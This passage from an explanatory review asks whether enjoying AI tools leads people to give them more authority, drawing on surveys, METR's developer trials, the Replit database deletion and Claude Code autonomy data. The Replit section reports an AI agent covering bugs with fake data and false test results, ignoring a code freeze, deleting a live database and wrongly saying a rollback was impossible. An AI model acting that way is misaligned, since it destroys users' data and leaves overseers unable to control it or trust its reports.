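| Through ease of use, then performance expectancy | 0.194 × 0.112 × 0.382 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.352 |

Enjoyment's total effect of 0.352 nearly equals the 0.382 for performance expectancy, although its direct coefficient is only half as large. As in the ChatGPT meta-analysis, this result assumes that enjoyment influences perceived usefulness and not the reverse. If people instead look forward to the car because they expect it to be useful, the indirect effect of 0.149 should be attributed to usefulness, leaving enjoyment with little more than its direct coefficient.

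It is also doubtful that respondents distinguished enjoyment from performance expectancy. The estimated correlation between the two was 0.92, and that between performance expectancy and intention was 0.97. Both exceed 0.90, a common limit for treating scales as separate. Saravanos suggests that the answers may partly reflect a generally favourable view of automated cars and advises caution about small differences between the coefficients. The model explained 83% of the variation in intention, but near-duplicate questions would also produce a high figure.

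In an earlier L3Pilot survey of only European drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, enjoyment, social influence and performance expectancy were the three most important predictors, according to Saravanos. In the 17-country data, enjoyment fell behind the other two. Drivers outside Europe may care more about usefulness, but Saravanos fitted a single model to everyone and did not compare regions. The scales also overlap so much that modest differences between samples could change the order. The two analyses share a project, a model, a set of statements and probably many of the same European respondents, so they aren't independent tests.

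Both analyses also dropped a statement about using the time in the car for other activities, because it fitted poorly with the other statements about performance. But it was the statement most closely connected with giving up control, and the remaining measures don't distinguish a driver who would watch the road throughout from one who would watch a film.

Among these drivers, enjoyment predicted intention about equally well whether they had used many driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, or none. In the 2012 study of mobile internet users, by contrast, enjoyment mattered most to newcomers. The drivers' result is weak evidence against the idea that enjoyment matters less as novelty wears off, because people who have used cruise control may still find a self-driving car entirely new.

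### Roles and everyday tasks

Other surveys ask about handing over particular jobs, and in these surveys trust is the strongest predictor of willingness. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses a summer 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average across countries, 75.7% agreed that they would use an AI companion, 60.6% would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 49.8% would let an AI teach their child, and 45.3% would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

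The ranking makes sense if people give an AI less authority where mistakes do more harm, but the wording may have contributed to it. The companion and mental health statements begin with "I would use", and the teacher and doctor statements with "I would let". The companion's job was also to support people "in day-to-day tasks", which could mean keeping a shopping list. Agreeing to use an AI for that hands over much less authority than letting one make a diagnosis.

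Trust in information found online was the best predictor of willingness to accept an AI in all four roles. The model predicted that 30.4% of people one standard deviation below average on trust would accept an AI doctor, compared with 54.5% of those one standard deviation above. The gap was smaller for an AI companion, at 82.0% and 90.8%. Yankouskaya and colleagues contradict themselves on whether a high score on their trust question means more trust or less, but they interpret the results as if it means more. Nationality mattered about as much as trust. After adjustment for individual differences, predicted willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the most and least willing countries.

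They did not measure enjoyment, but they did measure loneliness because they expected lonely people to want an AI companion. Loneliness changed the predicted share of people accepting one by only 0.2 percentage points. Enjoyment could still matter, since people who are not lonely can also find a companion entertaining.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked about smaller jobs. Its 289 US respondents, all with some experience of AI, each considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). The average rating was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0%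 of cases and none of it in 16.0%.

This table shows how the answers varied with each factor when the others were held fixed. Each figure is for a one-point increase on a five-point scale, except for previous use, which was a yes-or-no question.

| Factor | Change in how much of the task people would hand over |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent to complete the task | +0.473 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a team with a human | +0.200 |
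| Having used AI for this task before | +0.164 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.074 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 |
| Concern about privacy | +0.003 (not significant) |

Someone who trusts the agent "a lot" would hand over about 0.95 points more than someone who trusts it "a little". Someone who is "very worried" about fulfilment would hand over only 0.15 points less than someone who is "slightly worried".

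These results are the main evidence against the idea that pleasure drives delegation, but they don't rule it out. Wheeler and colleagues did not ask whether people enjoy using AI. Their closest question was about overall attitude to AI, which made no detectable difference once trust was held fixed (0.028). But if liking AI leads people to trust it, holding trust fixed hides that part of its influence. The trust question also resembles the outcome, since a person who has decided to let an AI book their flights is unlikely to say they don't trust it to.

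Previous use is equally hard to interpret, since it could reflect habit or good experience with the AI. People may also have first tried AI because they wanted to be rid of the task.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to do the task, and concluded that many want it to do much of the work while a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This respondent would delegate most of the job but keep authority over the decision. But only 8.8% of the classifiable answers explicitly kept review, approval or a final decision for the user, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. The question did not mention approval, so people who left it out may have taken it for granted or may not have cared.

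Employees seem to hold back authority too. Wheeler and colleagues summarise *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford audit of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations by Shao and colleagues (2025). Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. If the experts are right, workers want to hand over less than AI can handle, which is the opposite of over-reliance. They may also value something other than technical necessity, such as the satisfaction of doing the work.

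### Enjoying the tool and enjoying the task

A simple model shows how the pleasure of using a tool and the pleasure of doing the task can pull in opposite directions. Let t be the pleasure of using the tool, g the gain in time and quality from handing the task over, and s the pleasure of doing the task oneself. A person who is guided by these three things hands the task over when

t + g > s

Suppose a brother and sister each have 600 holiday photographs to sort. Both would pay £4 for the fun of using an AI assistant and £6 for the time it saves, so the assistant is worth £10 to each of them. The sister finds sorting tedious and would pay £5 to avoid it, so she hands the job over. The brother loves going through old pictures and values that at £12, so he keeps the job, even though he enjoys the tool as much as she does. If he would pay £3 more for the fun of using a new version, he would hand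 the job over too.

If a researcher asked a brother and sister only whether they enjoy "sorting photographs with AI", both might say yes, the brother because he likes the photographs and the sister because she likes using the AI. These two kinds of enjoyment could have opposite effects on how much people delegate, which could cancel out across a large sample.

Each survey covers one side of this. The Philippine statements are about the fun of interacting with AI, so they measure t. Wheeler and colleagues' question about a less exciting or fulfilling life is closer to s, and its coefficient is negative, as expected. The question doesn't measure enjoyment alone, because a person can like cooking without thinking life would be duller if a machine cooked on weekdays.

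Wheeler and colleagues asked about enjoyment more directly. People who had done a task before rated how they felt about doing it, from "very negative" to "very positive", and those who wanted little or no automation could give enjoying the task as a reason. The results section contains no findings on either question. Each person rated nine tasks, so the researchers could have checked whether the same person hands over more of the tasks they dislike. Differences in people's general enthusiasm for AI would not affect that comparison.

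The car survey has a similar gap. Its enjoyment scale measures how much people expect to enjoy using an automated car, but the model doesn't include how much they like driving. A commuter stuck in traffic every morning and someone who drives over mountain passes for fun may find the technology equally exciting, but the second would give up more enjoyment by letting the car drive.

Enjoying an AI tool could even reduce the authority people give it. Much of the fun of a chatbot comes from trying out ideas or seeing what it produces next, and an agent that works unattended offers none of that. A person who likes planning holidays with an assistant may use it every evening and still not want it to book the trip on its own, because then the planning would be over. In the model, t is largest when the person takes part and shrinks as the agent works alone. Enjoyment would then increase use while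 limiting the tool to giving advice or acting with approval. None of these surveys tests this, because none measures both enjoyment of the tool and how much it may do without approval.

### Opinions about systems people have not used

None of the surveys measured how often an AI system was right. They used various opinions instead:

| Survey | Closest measure of reliability | Experience with the system |
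|---|---|---|
| Hasselwander and colleagues | One of four statements on risk, about the reliability and trustworthiness of the assistant's services | None, as it had not been released |
| Du | Uncertainty about OpenClaw's reliability, and worry about incorrect or harmful results | All had used it |
| Saravanos | None; performance expectancy covers expected benefits | Not required |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | Trust in online information in general | Not required |
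| Wheeler and colleagues | Trust in an AI agent to complete the task | Some had used AI for the task |

Trust in online information has the least to do with an AI's reliability, because it describes the person rather than the AI. Someone who believes most of what they read online would presumably accept a bad AI doctor as readily as a good one. If this is why trusting people are more willing to accept an AI doctor, the result is a reason to worry about over-reliance, not evidence that people respond to reliability.

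Saravanos's model doesn't include drivers' trust in automated cars. In a survey of over 9,000 drivers in nine countries, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues added trust to the UTAUT2 factors because they considered it pivotal to acceptance. But people who know a car only from a description can't base their trust on how well it drives.

Wheeler and colleagues came closest to separating people's preferences from their doubts about reliability, by asking them to suppose that the AI could do the task completely. Most still wanted to keep part of the task for themselves. But some people may have taken "could do" to mean that the AI is able to finish the task, and others that it never makes a mistake, so they may have been answering different questions.

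Most of the answers are hypothetical. Wheeler and colleagues caution that preferences may change once people experience real errors, benefits and the effort of dealing with an agent. People might be put off by a single wrong booking, or stop checking after a month of correct ones.

Hypothetical questions also miss most of the ways enjoyment could lead people to hand over authority. People can't have a habit of using a car they have never driven, which is one reason Saravanos left habit out. They can't be annoyed by approval requests they haven't received, or stay with a default setting they haven't seen. Of the four routes from pleasure to authority, only the one in which liking a system makes it seem more competent can show up in answers about an imaginary system. The link between enjoyment and performance expectancy among drivers is consistent with that route, but it doesn't show how people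 behave after the hundredth approval request.

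## A trial in which programmers kept a tool that slowed them down

None of the surveys measured how much an AI tool helped the people who answered. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, measured this in a randomised trial of programmers in early 2025. The tools slowed the programmers down on average, but most of them believed otherwise and kept using the main tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

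### How the trial worked

The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and tasks took about two hours on average.

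On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search and edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Earlier studies of working programmers had counted lines of code or numbers of changes, which AI can push up without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this by fixing the list of tasks before the draw and measuring time. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

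log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means tasks took 19% longer. The forecast adjusts for differences in task size. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were somewhat bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for tasks without AI.

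### Felt speed and measured speed

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a job that would take 100 minutes by hand, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes, but it had actually raised it to about 119. Weeks of using the tools had hardly changed their opinion.

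Oddly, the developers had logged the times themselves. Their logs seem to have been accurate, since screen recordings of the same tasks gave almost the same slowdown (25% and 24%). But a developer could keep perfect records and still not notice the slowdown, because a log doesn't show how long a task done with the tool would have taken without it.

The developers could still tell which tasks suited AI better. Forecast and actual times for AI tasks correlated at 0.64, and AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they generally overestimated how much it would help. This is a problem for surveys that use perceived usefulness to measure real benefit, because a whole group of users can be wrong in the same direction.

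Becker and colleagues think this optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, since AI was optional and anyone who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The other likely causes were the developers' expertise, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of access to long-time contributors' unwritten knowledge.

### Did they trade speed for ease?

People might also put up with a slow tool because it makes the work easier. Becker and colleagues list this among ten factors with an unclear effect. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems". A third noticed no difference. One participant later wrote that repetitive jobs, such as producing many similar tests, were more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, though he didn't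 think it was faster.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Fewer than half had used it before, so some of those who kept it were new to it. Three quarters of the developers had been slower with AI, so many of them must also have kept Cursor. Becker and colleagues argue that those who kept it were probably getting something of value from it, because a misjudgement of speed seems unlikely to explain such high retention by itself.

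In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the programmer Sean Goedecke also treats the retention figure as strong circumstantial evidence that the work felt easier. He suggests that this ease may explain why developers misjudged their speed. If coding takes less concentration, people can do small jobs on the side or let their minds wander, and the time seems to pass faster. The recordings partly fit this explanation, since developers spent a slightly larger share of their time idle when they could use AI.

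If Goedecke is right, a comfortable tool seemed more effective than it was, which is close to the idea that liking a tool makes it look more competent. METR had data that could partly test this. Developers rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5, and a coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI, so comparing the average ratings would show whether AI made the work feel easier. The paper's discussion of ease relies instead on the comments and the retention figure. Effort also differs from enjoyment, since some programmers like hard problems, and METR's exit survey had no question about whether using AI was fun.

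The programmers may also have kept the tool because they believed it saved them a fifth of their time, whether or not they enjoyed using it.

A developer who knew that AI slowed them down could still reasonably choose to use it. If total effort is time multiplied by effort per minute, 119 minutes with AI are less tiring than 100 without it as long as each minute takes at least 16% less effort. That doesn't seem far-fetched. Goedecke says that he can start an agent when he is too tired to fix a bug himself, and then the alternative is getting nothing done. But METR's developers didn't believe they were losing time, so they can't have knowingly accepted the loss. To find out whether ease alone would keep them using the tool, someone would have to show each developer their own measured times and see who continued.

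### The developers kept checking

The developers were much more willing to keep using the tool than to give it authority over their code. In the exit survey, 75% said they typically read every line of AI-generated code they used, rather than skimming it or only checking that it worked. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All reported having to modify AI code, and 56% often made major changes to it. In the recorded sessions with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

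So the developers kept using the tool even though it slowed them down, but there is little sign that they gave it more authority than it deserved. Its output was often poor, and they treated it accordingly. They could be critical of the code and still misjudge the time because an expert can see a bad function on the screen but has no such evidence of a lost quarter of an hour.

The trial also gave the programmers unusually good reasons to check the AI's work, which someone building an app alone at the weekend doesn't have. Their projects had strict standards, another developer typically reviewed each change, and METR was recording their screens. Mistakes were therefore embarrassing, which made L high in the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when p × L > c. METR also paid them by the hour, so they didn't lose money by reading carefully, which kept c low.

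The 75% figure is also self-reported, and the other four of the 16 developers said they read less. It would be useful to know whether those four liked the tool more than the others did, but a comparison among 16 people could hardly settle that. The survey covered how developers read and edited code but not whether they let the agent run commands without asking, so the trial provides no evidence about auto-approve.

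### A second trial with newer tools

METR began another trial in August 2025 but lost confidence in the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial still produced results from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and over 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

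| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the data. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to account for those missing people and tasks. With assumptions that deliberately favour large speedups, its overall estimate rises from a 6% speedup to 20%.

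The slowdown was therefore found with the tools of early 2025, used by experts who knew their code very well. Programmers now often run several agents at once, which a trial of one task at a time can't capture. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. It regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

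The models have kept improving since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents raise coding productivity, but that code reviews then take longer and more changes need revision, which offsets some of the gain.

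People don't necessarily judge AI tools more accurately as the tools improve. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they had the 2025 result in mind. If so, evidence about measured benefit can lower people's estimates, but the employees may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

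### Why developers refused to work without AI

The refusals in the second trial seem at first to be the best evidence that developers enjoyed using AI. Some turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of them without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

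When METR invited one developer from the first trial to return, the developer replied "I'm torn", said they wanted to help, and then added "I really like using AI!" This is only one remark, so it is weak evidence, and people can like a tool because it is fun or because it gets a lot done.

Other comments mix speed, comfort and habit even more thoroughly. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because doing them without AI would feel "so painful". That feeling comes from expecting to lose 18 hours. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is both quicker and less tiring than walking.

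METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that the main reason was that developers expected AI to speed them up more than before. It said that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too. The pay cut doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because a lower fee is less likely to make up for either lost time or lost pleasure.

Expected speed is the better-supported explanation. Developers mentioned it, the tools had improved, and people in the first trial had been able to tell which tasks suited AI. But METR didn't measure enjoyment, so we don't know how much it contributed. Developers' beliefs about speed had also been wrong by about 40 percentage points in 2025, so the refusals don't show that people respond to measured benefit.

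In the survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously and partly because employers get most of the benefit when employees work faster. If so, some of what employees would pay for may be easier or more pleasant work, although they could also be worried about falling behind their colleagues.

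The refusals don't show whether a developer reads the code or lets an agent run unattended. Some developers in the second trial did other work while their agents were busy, so they can't have watched every step. METR's survey also asked people what permissions they give their agents and how they review the results, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse those answers in its report. Comparing the answers with the share of salary each person would give up could show whether the people most attached to their tools also give them the most authority.

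## A founder, a coding agent he called addictive, and a deleted database

Most of the programmers in METR's first trial said they read every line of AI-generated code they used. People who practise vibe coding skip that step. They describe the software they want in ordinary language, run whatever the agent produces, and describe the problem if it doesn't work. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term in a February 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy wrote that he always chose "Accept All", no longer read the diffs (lists of changed lines) and pasted in error messages without comment. His coding tool still required his approval, but a user who accepts every change has in effect moved the tool up the ladder of authority to auto-approve.

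In July 2025 Jason Lemkin tried to build a commercial product with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build and publish apps in a web browser. Lemkin isn't a programmer. He founded SaaStr, a community and events business for people who run software companies. He posted almost daily about how much fun he was having, what he was spending and what went wrong.

### Nine days in July

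Press reports number the days of the experiment differently, so this section uses dates. On 12 July, in SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours and that publishing it was a "pure dopamine hit". He had already spent $200 on a second, more serious project and thought it was at most 10% finished. SaaStr later described this project as a matchmaking service for founders and executives, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes it as a front end for a database of business contacts.

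Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* quotes another early post in which Lemkin called the agent "more addictive than any video game I've ever played". The sentence before that begins "When it works", so his enjoyment depended partly on how well the agent performed.

The agent soon performed badly. According to a timeline by the security company Evoke Security (2025), by 12 July Lemkin was spending about 80% of his time testing the app by clicking through it. The next day the app stopped working, and he found that the agent had added fake people to the database. Gil says it also produced fake reports and a fake algorithm that made the app look like it worked.

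Lemkin kept going, and by 16 July he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to SaaStr's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill*. He had set no budget or spending alerts and expected to pay about $8,000 that month. He wrote "I need the hit" and put his chance of finishing the product at 50/50.

On 17 July he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and false test results. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says he was still fairly positive that evening. He then ordered a code freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his explicit permission. On 18 July he reported that it had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

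In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent's explanation for the deletion was that it had "panicked" at empty search results. A language model can generate a plausible excuse on request, so this is poor evidence of the cause. According to other replies, a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he was using the agent again on 19 July. On 20 July he posted that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and he said the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

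That same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit had begun to separate development databases from those used by live apps. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

### The authority he meant to give

The agent could do more than Lemkin realised, and his attempt to restrict it had no effect on what the software allowed.

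| Period | What Lemkin meant to allow | What the agent could actually do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 July | Auto-approve: build and test the app without asking | The same, plus change or delete live data |
| Code freeze, by 18 July | Approval of each action | No change |
| Renewed use, 19–20 July | Approval of each action, during a second freeze | No change |
| After Replit separated the databases | Auto-approve for building the app | Build and test the app, but not change live data by default |

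In its later account of the incident, SaaStr admits that it never occurred to the team that the test version and the live app shared one database, so Lemkin had unknowingly given the agent ongoing access to real records. Replit also had no planning-only mode, so even when he just wanted advice, he had to ask an agent that could change the app.

When the agent deleted the database, Lemkin was trying to take authority back from it. He had typed an instruction for a code freeze into the chat, but the agent still had all its permissions. The deletion is therefore a poor example of someone handing over too much authority because they were enjoying themselves.

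Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, developers of new apps had to move database changes into the live version by hand. Replit's *Development and production* explains that, for most apps, the agent can now read live data only through a copy it cannot alter. The safety of a user's records therefore no longer depends on whether the agent follows a typed instruction or on how the user feels about the agent.

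### Did enjoyment play a part?

The agent had access to the database from the start, before Lemkin could have grown fond of the tool or formed a habit. Of the four routes from pleasure to authority, only the default setting could explain that access, and a default doesn't require pleasure. Someone who found Replit tedious would have had the same shared database and the same ineffective freeze.

Enjoyment better explains what he did after 13 July. He had seen the agent put invented people into his database, yet he left it with access to real records for several more days and made no backup of his own. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, he later said he had been "completely addicted" at the time and listed "blind trust in the AI" among his mistakes.

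He also had a financial reason to continue. In the post where he wrote "I need the hit," he estimated that hiring developers would cost $50,000 to $150,000. If each attempt with Replit cost $8,000 and had a 50% chance of success, a working app would cost $16,000 on average, less than a third of his lowest estimate for developers. Someone who didn't enjoy using the agent could have kept going for the same reason.

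In that calculation, Lemkin estimated the chance that the agent would fail to finish the app, but not the chance that it would destroy something. The chance of an error had looked high since 13 July, and copying a database takes little effort, so a backup was clearly worthwhile. He may not have thought of one because he was absorbed in the work, because he wasn't a programmer, or because Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding", but his posts don't show which.

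He spent most of his time testing, so "blind trust" is also too strong. But he checked only what he could see on the screen, so he missed things like which database the agent was using.

The clearest case of over-reliance came after the deletion, when Lemkin believed the agent's statement that a rollback was impossible. He had caught it producing false reports only the day before, and, as The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide said that rollbacks covered database changes. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Enjoyment can hardly explain the mistake, because he was furious with Replit at the time and had written "I will never trust @Replit again". He seems not to have known how the product worked.

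Enjoyment can also increase risk without changing how much authority a person gives an agent. Lemkin spent over 100 hours with the agent in nine days, or more than 11 hours a day. Someone who uses an agent that much gives it many more chances to make a serious mistake than someone who uses it for an hour, even if both allow it to do the same things.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Lemkin, who was writing for an audience and, as The Stack notes, did not publish all his prompts. Some details are unclear. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes the same number in a passage about fictional people in the database. The case also became famous because of the deletion, while people who loved Replit and lost no data, or who lost data without enjoying the tool, didn't make the news. The case shows that a user can watch an agent fabricate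 records and still leave it with access to real ones, but it can't show how common this is or whether pleasure was the reason.

### Flow, trust and skipped review

Studies of other vibe coders help with both questions, though none tests the causal link directly. For *Good Vibrations?* (2025), Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had tried vibe coding and analysed 134 discussions on Reddit and LinkedIn. They propose that people who trust an AI let it make more of the decisions, which helps them reach flow, a state of effortless absorption in a task. The same trust leads them to accept more of its work without checking it.

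In this account, handing over authority can cause pleasure. One interviewee described vibe coding as "ceding a lot of decision-making authority to the agent" and called this "sort of intoxicating", because programmers normally have to make so many decisions themselves. If that is typical, the people who enjoy their agents most will tend to be those who have given them the most authority, even if enjoyment never caused anyone to hand over authority. Enjoyment and delegation could also reinforce each other.

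Some comments fit the idea that people skip checks because checking is unpleasant. One person reported that constant code review left them more mentally exhausted at the end of the day. Pimenova and colleagues recruited partly through a vibe coding forum and deliberately did not count how many people held each view, so we can't tell from their study how widespread this is.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The median person in all three groups agreed that curiosity or play was a reason for vibe coding. The groups did not differ significantly in their experiences, including flow, but they did in how they checked the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers.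 Non-developers were also more willing to let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention.

Groups that had similar amounts of fun thus checked very differently, which suggests that skill matters more than fun. Reading code takes a professional some time, but many non-developers can't do it at all. Within each group, however, the people who had the most fun might still have checked the least, which Fawzy and colleagues' comparisons between groups can't show. The wider literature doesn't help much either. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) reviewed 144 sources on audiences and tasks, 78% of which addressed novices or non-programmers, but it reports no finding on how novices and experts differ.

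A person can enjoy vibe coding and still limit what they use it for. The programmer Simon Willison says he really enjoys it and finds it useful for prototypes (*Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, Willison, 2025). He also thinks it fails to produce maintainable code for live products, and that developers must take responsibility for the code they put their names to.

### He kept the agent and restricted it

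Four days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted" and that users must understand what data the agents can access, but he also announced that he would keep using Replit. In his explanation, which SFist reproduces, he says he is "not even a fan at this point" of the company and lists "I Know It" as the app's first advantage. He had tried a competitor the day before, so staying was more a deliberate choice than a habit. He already knew Replit's faults and didn't want to learn those of another product.

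Over the following weeks he gave Replit's agent narrower jobs. For a startup valuation calculator, he worked out the statistics separately and gave the agent finished tables to display. He kept SaaStr's main archive of articles on its old website, out of the agent's reach. He tested with real data and asked founders to try the apps before wider release. Even so, it took three weeks to find an error that skewed valuations of smaller deals by 37%. The app from July had still not launched.

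The agent's reliability can't have been his only reason for staying, or he would have left in July. But he didn't give the agent back its old freedom. Like METR's programmers, he kept using a flawed tool and limited how it could affect his work.

By 2026, SaaStr had given its agents much more authority. 10K, an agent it built on Replit, runs most of its marketing and sends email campaigns by itself, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder. In SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* (2026), Lemkin advises companies to review everything a new agent produces for 30 days before relying on it, so that its authority is based on observed performance. He credits better models and months of feedback for the agents' improvement.

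His own enjoyment doesn't explain this increase very well. According to SaaStr's *I Vibe Coded 10 Apps Used Almost a Million Times*, he was taking a 90-day break from vibe coding when a colleague built 10K. He still called vibe coding "genuinely addictive" but had found it exhausting. The evidence that 10K is reliable is thin. SaaStr reports that a campaign to 331 investors had no "send failures", which shows that the emails went out but not that their contents were correct. SaaStr also has reasons to be positive, since it teaches companies how to use agents and had Masad on stage at its 2026 conference.

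## Usage records of a coding agent: approval becomes a habit

Lemkin's posts cover one user, while Anthropic has records of how a very large number of people use its coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses these records to measure how often people let the agent act without asking, and how that changes with experience. Unlike the surveys, the study measures delegation directly. But the records consist of clicks, settings and transcripts, and Anthropic did not measure whether people enjoyed using the agent.

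### Auto-approval and interruptions both rise

In late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic divides the work into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve, by user's experience | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
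| Turns that users interrupt, by user's experience | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who approves every action can steer the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. Still, even experienced users let the agent finish over 90% of turns without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

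Not every interruption is a check on the agent's work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. The figures for auto-approval and interruptions are also separate, so they don't show whether the same people do both. Experienced users could include one group that approves everything and walks away and another that watches closely and interrupts often.

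The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, the longest turns would have jumped with each release. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, so turns would also lengthen if it asked less often. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that this happened because many new users arrived and people returned from holiday projects to office work. If so, turn length depends on who is using the agent and for what, as well as on how much authority they give it.

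### Five explanations for the rise

At least five explanations fit the rise in auto-approval, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Why auto-approval would be higher among experienced users | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | They have seen the agent succeed and expect it to succeed again | Whether they go back to manual approval after a serious mistake |
| Habit | They approve automatically, so turning the requests off changes little for them | Whether they approve risky commands as fast as harmless ones |
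| Who stays | People who like the tool keep using it, and they auto-approved from the start | Following the same users over time |
| A cautious default | People who always wanted fewer requests take a while to change the setting | Giving some new users a different default |
| Real improvement | The agent has become better, or they have become better at directing it | Comparing new and experienced users on the same model and tasks |

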